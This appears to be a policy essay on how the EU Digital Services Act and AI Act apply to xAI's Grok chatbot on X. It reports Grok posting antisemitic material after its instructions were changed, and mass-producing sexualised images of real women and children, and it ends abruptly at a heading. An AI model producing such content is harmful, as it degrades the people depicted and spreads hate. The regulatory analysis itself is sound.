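# Platform Regulation and Model Regulation for Chatbots Embedded in Social Networks: The EU Digital Services Act and AI Act

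## Grok on X and the two European laws that apply to it

Grok is a chatbot that the American company xAI develops. It runs in several places, including the social network X, formerly Twitter, which xAI has owned since March 2025. When someone on X asks Grok a question or tells it to alter a photograph, the result often appears as a public post in the same thread as users' posts.

Two EU laws are relevant to such a post. The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, sets out the duties and liability of online intermediaries, including social networks. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many different products. Both laws are awkward to apply to a chatbot with its own social media account, because the drafters of the DSA mainly had in mind content that users upload, while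 those of the AI Act thought of AI as something a company puts on the market.

### What Grok does on X

Grok's public replies are probably its most widely seen function. A user tags @grok in a post, often with a question such as "is this real?", and the chatbot answers in its own post, usually in under 450 characters (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Every X user has had access to this function since early August 2025, with tighter limits for those who do not pay.

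In the peer-reviewed study *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on @grok in the last seven days of August 2025. They found that the chatbot answered about 62% of such requests over the following months. They also sorted 41,735 exchanges by purpose: about half sought information, 21.7% asked for a fact-check, 12.8% asked for an opinion or advice, and 12.4% were creative. Half of the replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, so any large-scale harm has to come either from the few replies that spread or from the sheer number of replies. The sample ended in mid-November 2025, some six weeks before the flood of images described below, so its figure for creative requests does not reflect that period.

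Grok's other functions on X are less public. A tab in the navigation bar opens a private chat, and users can post Grok's output from there directly to X. On its help page, X describes the chatbot as "an enhancement of X's functions" that runs on xAI's language model. A button at the top right of each post opens a chat window with an explanation of that post. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was presumably referring to this button when it wrote that X uses Grok to provide "contextual information" on posts (SCL, *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, 2026).

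Grok also makes and edits images. By April 2025, users of X's mobile app could press and hold a picture to have Grok edit it. In December 2025, X added an editing button to its website, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025). The button worked on anyone's pictures.

Grok's last function, which users never address directly, is to power X's recommendations, according to the platform's help page. On 20 January 2026, X published the code of its "For You" feed. PPC Land, a trade publication for online marketers, reported that the new design drops hand-built ranking features and relies on predictions from a Grok-based transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Technology from the same developer therefore writes some of the posts on X and helps determine which users see the others.

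xAI also offers Grok outside X, as a mobile app, a website and a service that other businesses can build on (xAI, 2025). X may pass public posts and users' exchanges with Grok to xAI for training, and Grok searches public X posts when it composes an answer.

### The model, the chatbot and the platform

In everyday speech "Grok" covers at least two things, and the legal debate needs them apart.

The *model* is the trained network that turns text or images into new text or images. The *AI system* is the product that a company builds on a model. It includes the interface, the instructions that accompany every request (the system prompt), the filters, and the code that selects which posts the model receives. One family of models can support several systems, so Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) examined the mobile app, the website and the @grok account as separate access points.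 The *platform* is X, which stores the posts, ranks them, and can take them down.

The distinction matters in practice because companies can change each layer without changing the others. Retraining a model is slow and affects every product that uses it, while rewriting an instruction takes minutes and may affect only one access point. A platform can delete a post or suspend the chatbot's account without changing the model. When something goes wrong, the choice of law therefore depends partly on which layer is thought to have failed, and even Grok's makers have disagreed about that.

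### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI changed Grok's published instructions to tell the chatbot to assume that media viewpoints are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, the @grok account began posting antisemitic material. It linked people with Jewish surnames to "extreme leftist activism". When a user asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with the supposed problem, it named Adolf Hitler, and a later reply described camps with approval. The account also called itself "MechaHitler".

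X paused the replies that evening. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reproduced a post from the chatbot's account saying that xAI was removing the material and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Removing posts is routine platform moderation, while a filter that runs before publication is part of the chatbot.

Three days later xAI apologised and gave a fuller account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported. An update late on 7 July had restored outdated instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see how the output changed, and identified three lines. These instructed the chatbot to speak bluntly without fear of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context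 of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Together they led the chatbot to echo any hate speech already in a thread. The company removed the code, rebuilt the system around it and published the new system prompt.

xAI said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, gave a different diagnosis on 12 July. In a post quoted by Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the behaviour through the system prompt, "but there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation ...".

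The two explanations can both be right. An instruction to match the mood of a thread does damage only if the thread is already harmful and the model has learned to produce such material. xAI's ablation is decent evidence that the three lines triggered the behaviour, but the company was investigating itself, and the result does not show that a differently trained model would have followed those lines as readily. The platform also contributed, since the chatbot was imitating posts on X. The instructions are still the best-documented cause, and earlier changes to them had also caused problems. In February 2025 an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, what xAI called an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt led the chatbot to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball.

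### The sexualised images of December 2025 and January 2026

The second failure was much larger. In late December 2025, users began publicly asking @grok to undress people in photographs, put them in bikinis or arrange them in sexual poses. Many of the pictures showed real women who had not consented, and some showed children. The chatbot posted the results as replies. Interest surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Using an analytics company's data, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

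Most later writing on how many of these images were sexual repeats the estimates in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The Center, a campaigning research group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool sorted the sample with an F1 score of 95% (a measure that counts both missed images and false alarms). For images of children, the researchers also manually checked that the person was clearly under 18. They found 12,995 sexualised images, or 65% of the sample, of which 101 appeared to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, that gives about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

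The Center's figure of 3 million is a reasonable estimate of how many sexualised images Grok put on X, but a poor estimate of how many were illegal. The Center counted any photorealistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing as sexualised, along with images showing sexual poses or fluids. Its researchers did not see the prompts or the original pictures, so they could not say how many people had consented or how many of the originals were already sexual. The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, not counting errors in judging age.

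Two other counts used different definitions and also found many sexualised images. Conger and her co-authors used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images from the first week of January, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covered an earlier sample of about 20,000 images, 53% of which contained people in minimal clothing. In that sample, 2% of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, four times the Center's share. This higher figure is less alarming than it looks, because it includes young people in any kind of picture and depends on an AI model's estimate of their age.

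Musk wrote in mid-January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok. Strictly speaking, the Center's estimate does not contradict him, since its definition did not require nudity. But Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces child abuse imagery, had found that people were using Grok's standalone app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

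X responded in steps, each covering only some of the ways to reach Grok. It first warned that users who prompted Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Around 8 January it limited image generation through the @grok account to paying subscribers. That stopped free users from making requests in public replies, but TechSpot (2026) noted that the editing tools on the website and in the mobile app still worked. On 14 January X announced that the @grok account would stop editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for all users, and that X would block the generation of such images in countries where they are illegal. The next morning the Associated Press, using a free account, found the "Edit image" button on X still available, along with the standalone app and website, according to PBS News' *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI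 in places where it's illegal* (2026).

The measures had an effect where they applied. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that by 13 and 14 January the share of @grok images showing people in minimal clothing had dropped from about half to under 10%. The same update describes far more explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts, from Grok's own app and website. X and xAI had evidently restricted particular access points without removing the ability to generate such images from every Grok product.

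Nor did the problem end that winter. Researchers could still get fake nudes out of the chatbot in June, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images*. In September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that it continued to generate banned content, a finding that Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, passed on from the *New York Times*. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

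### The Digital Services Act

The DSA applies to companies that transmit or store other people's content for users in the EU. Their duties depend on the type of service and increase with its size. Under the hosting exemption, a company that stores users' posts is not liable for illegal ones if it does not know of them, or if it acts promptly once it does. Social networks have further duties, such as handling complaints.

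The heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms. These are platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, that the Commission has formally designated. X is one of them. Under Article 34 such a platform must assess every year the systemic risks that stem from its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Yaşar (2026), in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, sets out the four groups of risk that the article lists:

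- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

Sexualised pictures of real women and children involve at least the first and last of these risks. Article 35 then requires the platform to reduce the risks it has found, through measures that can include testing and adapting its algorithms.

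Before a very large platform launches a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on its risks, it must also carry out an ad hoc risk assessment, a separate study for that launch. Much of the argument about Grok is about this duty, because X added the chatbot to its service piece by piece, and each addition may have needed its own assessment.

The Commission supervises very large platforms on these points and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. It works with the Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority of the country where the platform has its EU base. For X, this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok on X in January 2026 (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

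### The AI Act

The AI Act applies regardless of how many users a system or model has. Its duties begin when someone places an AI system or model on the EU market, puts a system into service, or uses one. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or model and put it on the market, from deployers, who use a system under their own authority. xAI develops Grok's models and is therefore their provider.

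The duties for AI systems depend on how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, from banned practices, through high-risk uses such as scoring exams or sorting job applications, down to systems with little or no risk. A general chatbot on a social network does not ordinarily count as high-risk, but it must meet transparency rules. Since 2 December 2026, for example, providers of generative systems that were already on the market before August have had to mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form.

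The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Every provider of such a model has basic duties, mainly documentation. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risk, a term the DSA uses with a different meaning. In the AI Act the risk has to come from the model's high-impact capabilities, while in the DSA it has to come from the design, operation or use of a very large service.

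An amendment that the EU made to the AI Act in July also closely fits the Grok affair. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in "sexually explicit activities", without explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban's wording is narrower than the definition behind the 3 million estimate. That study counted an image of a woman in an ordinary bikini as sexualised, but such an image does not obviously show intimate parts or sexual activity.

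Under the AI Act, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and certain AI systems, while national authorities supervise most other systems. The Commission therefore has different roles and powers under the two laws.

The two laws differ in reach. If someone makes a fake nude by hand in a photo editor and posts it on X, the DSA applies but the AI Act does not. If someone makes the same picture in Grok's standalone app and keeps it on a phone, the AI Act applies, and the DSA's rules for very large platforms cover the app only if it counts as a system related to X. The @grok account generates and publishes the picture in a single step, so both laws apply.

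### The order of events

The two laws took effect in stages, and Grok was changing at the same time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The EU adopts the DSA |
| November 2023 | xAI launches Grok |
| December 2023 | The Commission opens its first DSA proceedings against X, on matters other than Grok |
| February 2024 | The DSA applies in full |
| June 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act |
| February 2025 | The AI Act's first eight prohibitions take effect |
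| 8 July 2025 | @grok posts antisemitic material |
| August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| Late December 2025 to early January 2026 | @grok posts millions of sexualised images |
| 14 January 2026 | X announces limits on editing pictures of real people |
| 26 January 2026 | The Commission opens a DSA investigation into Grok on X |
| 27 July 2026 | Amendments to the AI Act enter into force |
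| 2 December 2026 | The AI Act's ban on "nudification" systems takes effect |

The DSA had applied in full for almost two years when the images spread, but the prohibition written for that kind of image was still eleven months away.

Meta has also built a chatbot, Meta AI, into its networks Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Like the group behind X, Meta both develops AI models and runs the platforms. Grok is the harder case because so much of its output goes directly into public threads, and most of the available evidence concerns it.

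The day after the new ban took effect, Vergnolle (2026) asked in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* whether Europe needs more AI regulation or needs to enforce the rules it already has. The underlying question of legal design is whether the EU should govern such a chatbot through the platform that carries its posts, through the model and system that produce them, or through both, and if both, in what order.

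## The case for regulating the chatbot through the platform

Supporters of using the DSA begin with the fact that Grok's images appeared on a social network. According to *Two pillars, one ecosystem*, an article in the media-law journal MediaLaws, the DSA deals with the services that carry information to the public, and the AI Act with much of the technology inside them. Supporters argue that if circulation did much of the damage, the DSA is the natural law to use. They add that its relevant duties already applied when the images spread, and that it covers harmful effects of lawful posts, which no list of banned AI practices does.

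### Why distribution matters

Software that undresses people in photographs existed before Grok could do it. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cited *Wired*'s finding that people had also used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make such images, and noted that specialised "nudifier" tools reach millions of people. So the ability of xAI's model cannot by itself explain why so many of these images appeared on X. Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told The New York Times (2026) that earlier tools lacked Grok's distribution and ease of use, and that nobody had built them into a large platform in the same way.

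Ease of use depends partly on the chatbot, but distribution and integration are features of X. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* notes that Grok's output on X is public by default, whereas the user of a standalone chatbot must choose to share a picture. Someone on X who wanted Grok to undress a woman in an image could also reply to a photograph she had already posted there, and the result appeared underneath it, where she and her followers were likely to see it.

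Image counts support this up to a point. Over 24 hours in early January, the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 images an hour from the @grok account that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying", according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That was about 85 times the average for specialised websites, which was 79 new images an hour in the same analysis, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's X may have become the leading platform for non-consensual deepfakes* reported. Oh's figures are good evidence that X had become the main place where such pictures appeared in public. They are weak evidence about who produced the most, because a count of this kind probably misses most of what nudifying apps make, since apps can send images privately to customers without publishing them.

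MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* argues that if X's recommender system promotes Grok's images, the risk becomes structural rather than limited to isolated outputs. This is plausible, particularly now that a Grok-based model ranks the feed, but amplification is the least documented part of the case. Many of Grok's replies in autumn 2025 had low view counts, which suggests that the feed was not promoting them much.

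The harm does not depend on a large audience, though. According to a comment from the University of Oxford, such images are so easy to make that women face an "ever-present threat" and take less part in public life online, for fear that someone will sexualise them or publish their private details. A platform can create that threat even if each picture gets only a handful of views, so long as anyone can make one in public from any woman's post.

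### Duties that already exist

Vergnolle argues most directly for enforcement. Child sexual abuse material is the easiest test for a regulator, she reasons, because nobody seriously disputes that it is illegal. If the Commission cannot secure meaningful consequences there, she sees little prospect for harder cases such as disinformation and addictive design. She therefore doubts that the best way forward is to add new provisions instead of vigorously enforcing the existing ones.

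In her view, Grok's safeguards failed because the companies removed them or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and compares that with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year. Her account is also a reason not to expect much from new rules, since a company that neglects its duties under one law because doing so is profitable may well do the same under another.

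MediaLaws reaches a similar conclusion from the victims' perspective. Data protection law, criminal law, image rights and the DSA already offer ample grounds for action against sexual deepfakes, and the main difficulty is getting authorities to use them. The article acknowledges that the DSA does not serve victims well. Victims must report each image separately, large platforms may be slow to act, and other users can upload the same image again as soon as it is removed.

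The University of Oxford comment raises the question of how a system built into a major platform could allow this conduct if the law already prohibited it. Perhaps nobody enforced the duties in time. Or the duties may have been unable to stop a launch, in which case stricter enforcement would have changed less than Vergnolle hopes. The answer depends on what the DSA requires, and when.

### Harm that is lawful

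The AI Act prohibits a practice only if it meets every condition of a ban. A 2025 Commission staff paper compares the bans on manipulative and exploitative AI systems with the DSA and finds that they apply to "a subset of AI practices" that DSA obligations also cover. The paper predates the ban on nudification systems, which also applies only when all its conditions are met.

Apart from the spread of illegal content, the risks that the DSA requires very large platforms to assess are all "actual or foreseeable negative effects" (Council of the EU, 2022). According to Recital 84, part of the DSA's explanatory preamble, platforms should also focus on information that is not illegal but contributes to these risks.

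Bikini pictures of real women may escape the ban on nudification, but 100,000 of them, made without consent and posted under the women's own photographs, have a foreseeable effect in relation to gender-based violence. Similarly, if a chatbot states the wrong election date as fact, no AI Act ban covers the unintended error and no court would call the individual post a crime, but a platform with tens of millions of users has to consider the effect of the chatbot repeating it all day.

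### What X would have had to do before launching image editing

X's mobile app already let users edit pictures with Grok in April 2025. According to Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*, the feature behind the scandal, which let users send Grok a prompt and have the bot post the edited photograph, launched on 29 December. Articles 34 and 35 and part of Article 42 apply before a launch like that, while Articles 37 and 40 apply mostly afterwards.

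Article 34 of the DSA requires a platform to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" its systemic risks, including those that come from how people use the service. It must do this every year and before launching functions "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The DSA does not define "critical", but Recital 79 tells platforms to weigh how severe and how probable a harm is, and suggests considering how many people it could affect and how hard it would be to undo. A tool that lets anyone alter anyone's photograph in public poses a high risk by all four measures. X could reply that the December feature added little to what the app already did, but in that case it should have carried out the assessment in April.

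For image editing, the four groups of risk would have raised fairly concrete questions:

- *Illegal content.* Will users get sexual images of children out of it? Recital 80 names child sexual abuse material as an example of this risk.
- *Fundamental rights.* What happens to the dignity, privacy and personal data of someone who appears in a photograph and has not agreed to the edit?
- *Civic discourse, elections and public security.* Will the tool produce convincing fakes of politicians? AI Forensics later found deepfakes of political figures among two thousand user conversations with Grok, though nudity and sexual activity dominated the sample.
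- *Gender-based violence, minors and well-being.* Who will the targets be, and what will it do to them to find the picture under their own post?

X would also have had to examine how its recommender system, moderation and terms of use affect each risk, and whether people could use automation to exploit the feature. Under recital 90, it should have tested its assumptions with the groups most affected, in this case women's and children's organisations. It would have had to keep the supporting documents for at least three years in case the Commission or the Irish regulator asked for them.

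MediaLaws notes that people had discussed and documented non-consensual pornography as a risk of generative AI for years, and argues that this predictability matters legally. Article 34 requires X to assess diligently what is likely to happen, regardless of whether it intended the images or could have prevented every one. An assessment that overlooked the best-known misuse of image generators would be hard to call diligent.

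Article 35 requires a platform that has found a risk to mitigate it with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, paying particular attention to their effect on fundamental rights. The article lists eleven kinds of measure, including changing the design of a feature, speeding up the handling of complaints, testing and adapting algorithms, adding staff or other resources, and protecting children. Platforms can choose which measures to take, so X could have chosen others, so long as they worked.

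Yaşar argues that if Grok counts as a system related to X, as she thinks it well may, X's mitigation has to cover the making of images as well as their spread, through safeguards in the chatbot and the model. The European Commission had already taken a similar line on elections in its 2024 guidelines under Article 35, which addressed platforms whose services can be used to *create* deceptive AI content separately from those whose services can spread it. It recommended that platforms in the first group run adversarial tests ("red-teaming") before release, using outside experts as well as their own staff; release the system in stages; and install filters that catch forbidden prompts.

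Those guidelines are recommendations and concern elections, so X did not break the law merely by ignoring them, but they show what a careful launch would have involved. A tester would have tried the obvious request within minutes. A release to a small group would have produced hundreds of bad images instead of millions, and a filter could have refused many of the prompts. The restrictions that X put on the @grok account in January reduced such images there, and X could probably have imposed them from the start.

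Point (k) of the article deals specifically with deepfakes but is of limited use here. It suggests prominent markings for generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble real people, objects or events and falsely appear to be authentic. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *The EU's high-stakes bet on taming deepfakes*, reads this as a deliberate choice to make labelling, not removal, the main remedy for deepfakes that are deceptive but otherwise lawful. A label makes sense for a fake news photograph, but a picture that @grok posts in answer to a public request to undress someone deceives almost nobody in the thread, and labelling it would do little for the woman it shows. Marking becomes more important when people copy the picture elsewhere, which is presumably why the European Commission recommended labels that stay attached when other users share the content.

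Faster removal would not have been enough either. Recital 87 of the DSA mentions 24 hours as a benchmark for processing valid notices of illegal hate speech. At the rate Oh measured, @grok would have posted about 160,000 more sexualised images in that time. Measures against machine-produced content therefore need to take effect before publication.

Article 42 would have required X to send its assessment and mitigation measures to the European Commission and Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán "without undue delay upon completion". Since Article 34 requires the assessment before deployment, the regulators should have received it at about the time of the launch, if not earlier. The Commission reads this timing strictly, and its investigation covers whether X conducted and transmitted an ad hoc report before it deployed Grok's functions.

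The public would have had to wait longer, because Article 42 sets the publication deadline at three months after the platform receives its annual audit report. The platform may also remove confidential passages from the public version. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which the national regulators and the Commission work together, has confirmed that the duty to publish includes ad hoc reports.

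Neither article gives the Commission a veto. X could have submitted its report and switched the feature on the same day without breaching the duty to report. The report is useful because it commits the company to a position. If X had written that the feature carried no serious risk, the Commission could have held that against it as soon as the images appeared. If X had identified the risk, the Commission could have asked what X had done about it.

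Article 37 requires a very large platform to pay an independent organisation to audit its compliance with its DSA duties at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the 12 months before the audit, must commit to selling it none in the 12 months after, and may not take a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. The auditor then issues an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the platform has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it will not.

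X did not need an auditor's approval to launch image editing, but an earlier audit could have helped. Grok had been available on X well before December 2025, so an auditor checking compliance with Article 34 could have asked for the risk assessments of its existing functions. A critical opinion on those assessments would have been a warning about image editing.

Under Article 40, the Commission and the Irish regulator can request data from X and require it to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. Researchers vetted by the national regulator can obtain non-public data if they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The platform has 15 days to object that it lacks the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets, and the regulator decides whether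 to accept the objection. Other researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, are entitled to data that is publicly accessible on the platform, in real time where technically possible.

Researcher access to X's data could have filled the largest gap in the evidence about Grok, which concerns consent. A vetted researcher could have asked X for the prompts and original photographs that the Center for Countering Digital Hate lacked, and for the number of requests that Grok refused. A researcher studying the editing function that X's app had offered since April might even have warned of what happened in December. This route was new, since the Commission adopted the rules for qualified researchers only on 2 July 2025, according to Goodwin's *Three laws, one challenge*. It does work for AI features inside larger services. The research group AlgorithmWatch is using it to study whether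 Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026).

If X had followed Articles 34 and 35 in good faith, it would very probably have launched the feature with restrictions or not at all. To that extent, Vergnolle is right that Europe had the rules it needed for this case. But the articles that apply before a launch depend on the platform's own diligence, and outsiders are brought in mostly under articles that apply afterward.

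### Platforms assess themselves

Critics of the DSA focus on that weakness. X's annual reports omitted Grok, and Vergnolle herself asks how effective self-assessment can be when a platform may decide arbitrarily which services to include. The first official overview of systemic risks, published in November 2025, also relied on data from the platforms, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*. In *From First to Second Iteration*, the advocacy groups Liberties and EPD studied how platforms treated elections and public debate in their second round of reports. They found little sign of learning and warned that current enforcement may entrench compliance work instead of encouraging platforms to redesign their services.

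Supporters answer that auditors, researchers and the Commission can all check a platform's self-assessment. For the second edition of the official overview, the European Board for Digital Services drew on audits, academics and civil society groups as well as the platforms' own reports. Vergnolle proposes that the Commission use the X case to set clear limits on what a platform may leave out. The AI Act has the same weakness, since the providers of advanced models also assess their own systemic risks.

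These answers work well when a report is bad, but less well when it is missing. If a platform skips the assessment before a launch, an auditor has no document to criticise, and an outsider has to notice the omission. In this case the Commission opened its investigation four weeks after the feature appeared, when millions of people had already seen what the assessment should have predicted.

### The duties are open-ended

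A company that wants to comply may struggle to find out how much testing is "reasonable" or when a measure is "effective", and one that does not want to comply has plenty of room to argue. The Commission staff paper published by the Council of the EU calls the DSA's risk duties "generic" compared with the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems. It also acknowledges that DSA measures may not always be enough against manipulative AI, where an outright ban gives authorities a stronger mandate.

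The official bodies have been slow to fill in the detail. Article 35 requires the European Board for Digital Services to include best practices for reducing risk in its yearly reports. The Board has produced two so far, and in the second, adopted in July 2026, it still declines to call any practice "best" or even "good". It says that later editions will aim to identify such practices as experience accumulates, and that nothing in the report is guidance on how to comply.

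Defenders of the DSA regard its open wording as a strength. A law adopted in October 2022, before the public had used ChatGPT or Grok, can reach a chatbot only because it describes risks instead of listing technologies. The vagueness may also be less of an obstacle than it looks. After a series of exercises with researchers, Marsh (2024) concluded in *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act* that many of their difficulties were practical, not conceptual, and that they could identify possible systemic risks without a settled definition. The Commission can issue guidelines when it wants more precision, as it did for elections. The Board's second report names AI features inside large platforms as a factor that can increase risks to minors, with sexual deepfakes as its example, so a platform can no longer easily claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

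The defenders' argument is more convincing for sexual images of children, because the platform knows what it must prevent. The DSA's open wording is more troubling for lawful content. It can cover misleading answers and cruel pictures, but it also lets a regulator press a platform to suppress satire. The European Commission acknowledged this risk in its election guidelines, which ask platforms to consider political expression, parody and satire before they act against lawful AI content. However, a platform that fears a fine may give them little consideration.

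### The law reaches a chatbot only on a designated platform

Articles 34 to 42 of the DSA apply to X because the Commission has designated it. They do not apply to a chatbot on a small network or to one that someone runs on a home computer. According to the staff paper published by the Council of the EU, only the AI Act's risk rules apply when a developer offers the same model directly to other businesses. A regulator who relies on the DSA alone might therefore make the @grok account safer while the same model remains in use, unchanged, elsewhere.

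On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category with much the same duties as very large online platforms. ChatGPT must meet these duties by January 2027 (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine, who work at a Brussels technology policy consultancy, say the decision confirms that the DSA can cover services that did not exist when legislators drafted it. A chatbot outside a social network can face the DSA's heaviest duties if enough people use it.

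The answer is partial because the Commission designated ChatGPT on the basis of its search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that most people use ChatGPT through the chat window, which does not necessarily search the web. It remains unclear whether the duties extend to ordinary conversations. The process was also slow. Vermeulen and Lemoine had explored ways of bringing ChatGPT under these rules in 2023, and the Commission had treated it as a search engine for the DSA's general duties since 2024.

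The 45-million-user threshold is harder to defend for this kind of harm. According to *The European Commission has published its first report under Article 91*, a summary by the Polish regulator UKE, the Commission found in a 2025 review that the threshold effectively captures services that may pose systemic risks to society. That finding is reasonable if risk grows with reach, as the argument from distribution assumes. But a nudifying app with two million users, far below the threshold, can do serious harm with individual private pictures, and its users may never post the results on any platform.

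## The case for regulating the model and the AI system

The AI Act's ban covers even nudifying apps that are too small for the DSA's heaviest duties. Supporters of the AI Act argue that the companies that train a model and build a chatbot on it can prevent abusive images from being made, whereas a platform can usually only stop them from spreading. They add that Grok also runs outside X, in xAI's own app and through a programming interface that lets other businesses' software send requests to the model.

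### Safeguards in training and design

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which added the ban on nudification systems to the AI Act, gives examples of safeguards against such images. While making the model, a developer can remove unwanted material from the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards apply to the chatbot, including careful instructions, filters on prompts and pictures, and limits on how people may use a feature. A platform that hosts another company's chatbot could detect abuse, handle reports and suspend the account, but it could not retrain the model.

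X is not in that position, because xAI owns it and can order changes at every level. The practical question for Grok is which law can make xAI use that control for all its products.

X's restrictions in January 2026 support regulating the finished chatbot at least as closely as the model. They worked on the @grok account within days, apparently without any retraining, although they did not stop Grok's app and website from producing explicit material. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, ask for safeguards in both the model and the chatbot and want companies to keep reviewing them.

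The AI Act can also cover tools that no large platform hosts. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked pictures and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It linked 50 members to such material, 46 of them women. Eight, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual imagery that was still online. Another 22 appeared on pages that placed a link to a nudifying app next to their biography or portrait.

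The researchers argue that the EU's rules apply only after the harm is done, rely on victims to find and report the images, and place the strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the harm is on small sites that often operate from abroad. They want regulation to move "upstream", towards the tools and the companies that supply them. Their audit covered only small sites, so it cannot show how the harm is divided between those sites and large platforms, but it does show that a law limited to designated platforms would miss a good deal of the harm.

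Small offshore sites are also hard to reach under the AI Act. Jarovsky points out that the maximum fine for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of €35 million and 7% of turnover, not the higher. A nudifying business with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €70,000.

Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the amendment through Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that there "was perceived to be a lacuna in the law" on deepfakes. The gap was in the rules for tools. X already had duties under the DSA when the images spread, but according to *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026), the AI Act at that time set no hard limits on making or sharing intimate images without consent, and the DSA could not reach nudifying apps outside the services it covers.

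### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act's duties for Grok began on different dates, and some gave products already on the market extra time.

| Duty | Who owes it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and copyright (Article 53) | Provider of any general-purpose model | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation and incident reports (Article 55) | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Same dates |
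| Telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)) | Provider of the chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of output (Article 50(2)) | Provider of the generating system | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclosing deepfakes (Article 50(4)) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2026 |

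### Duties for the model

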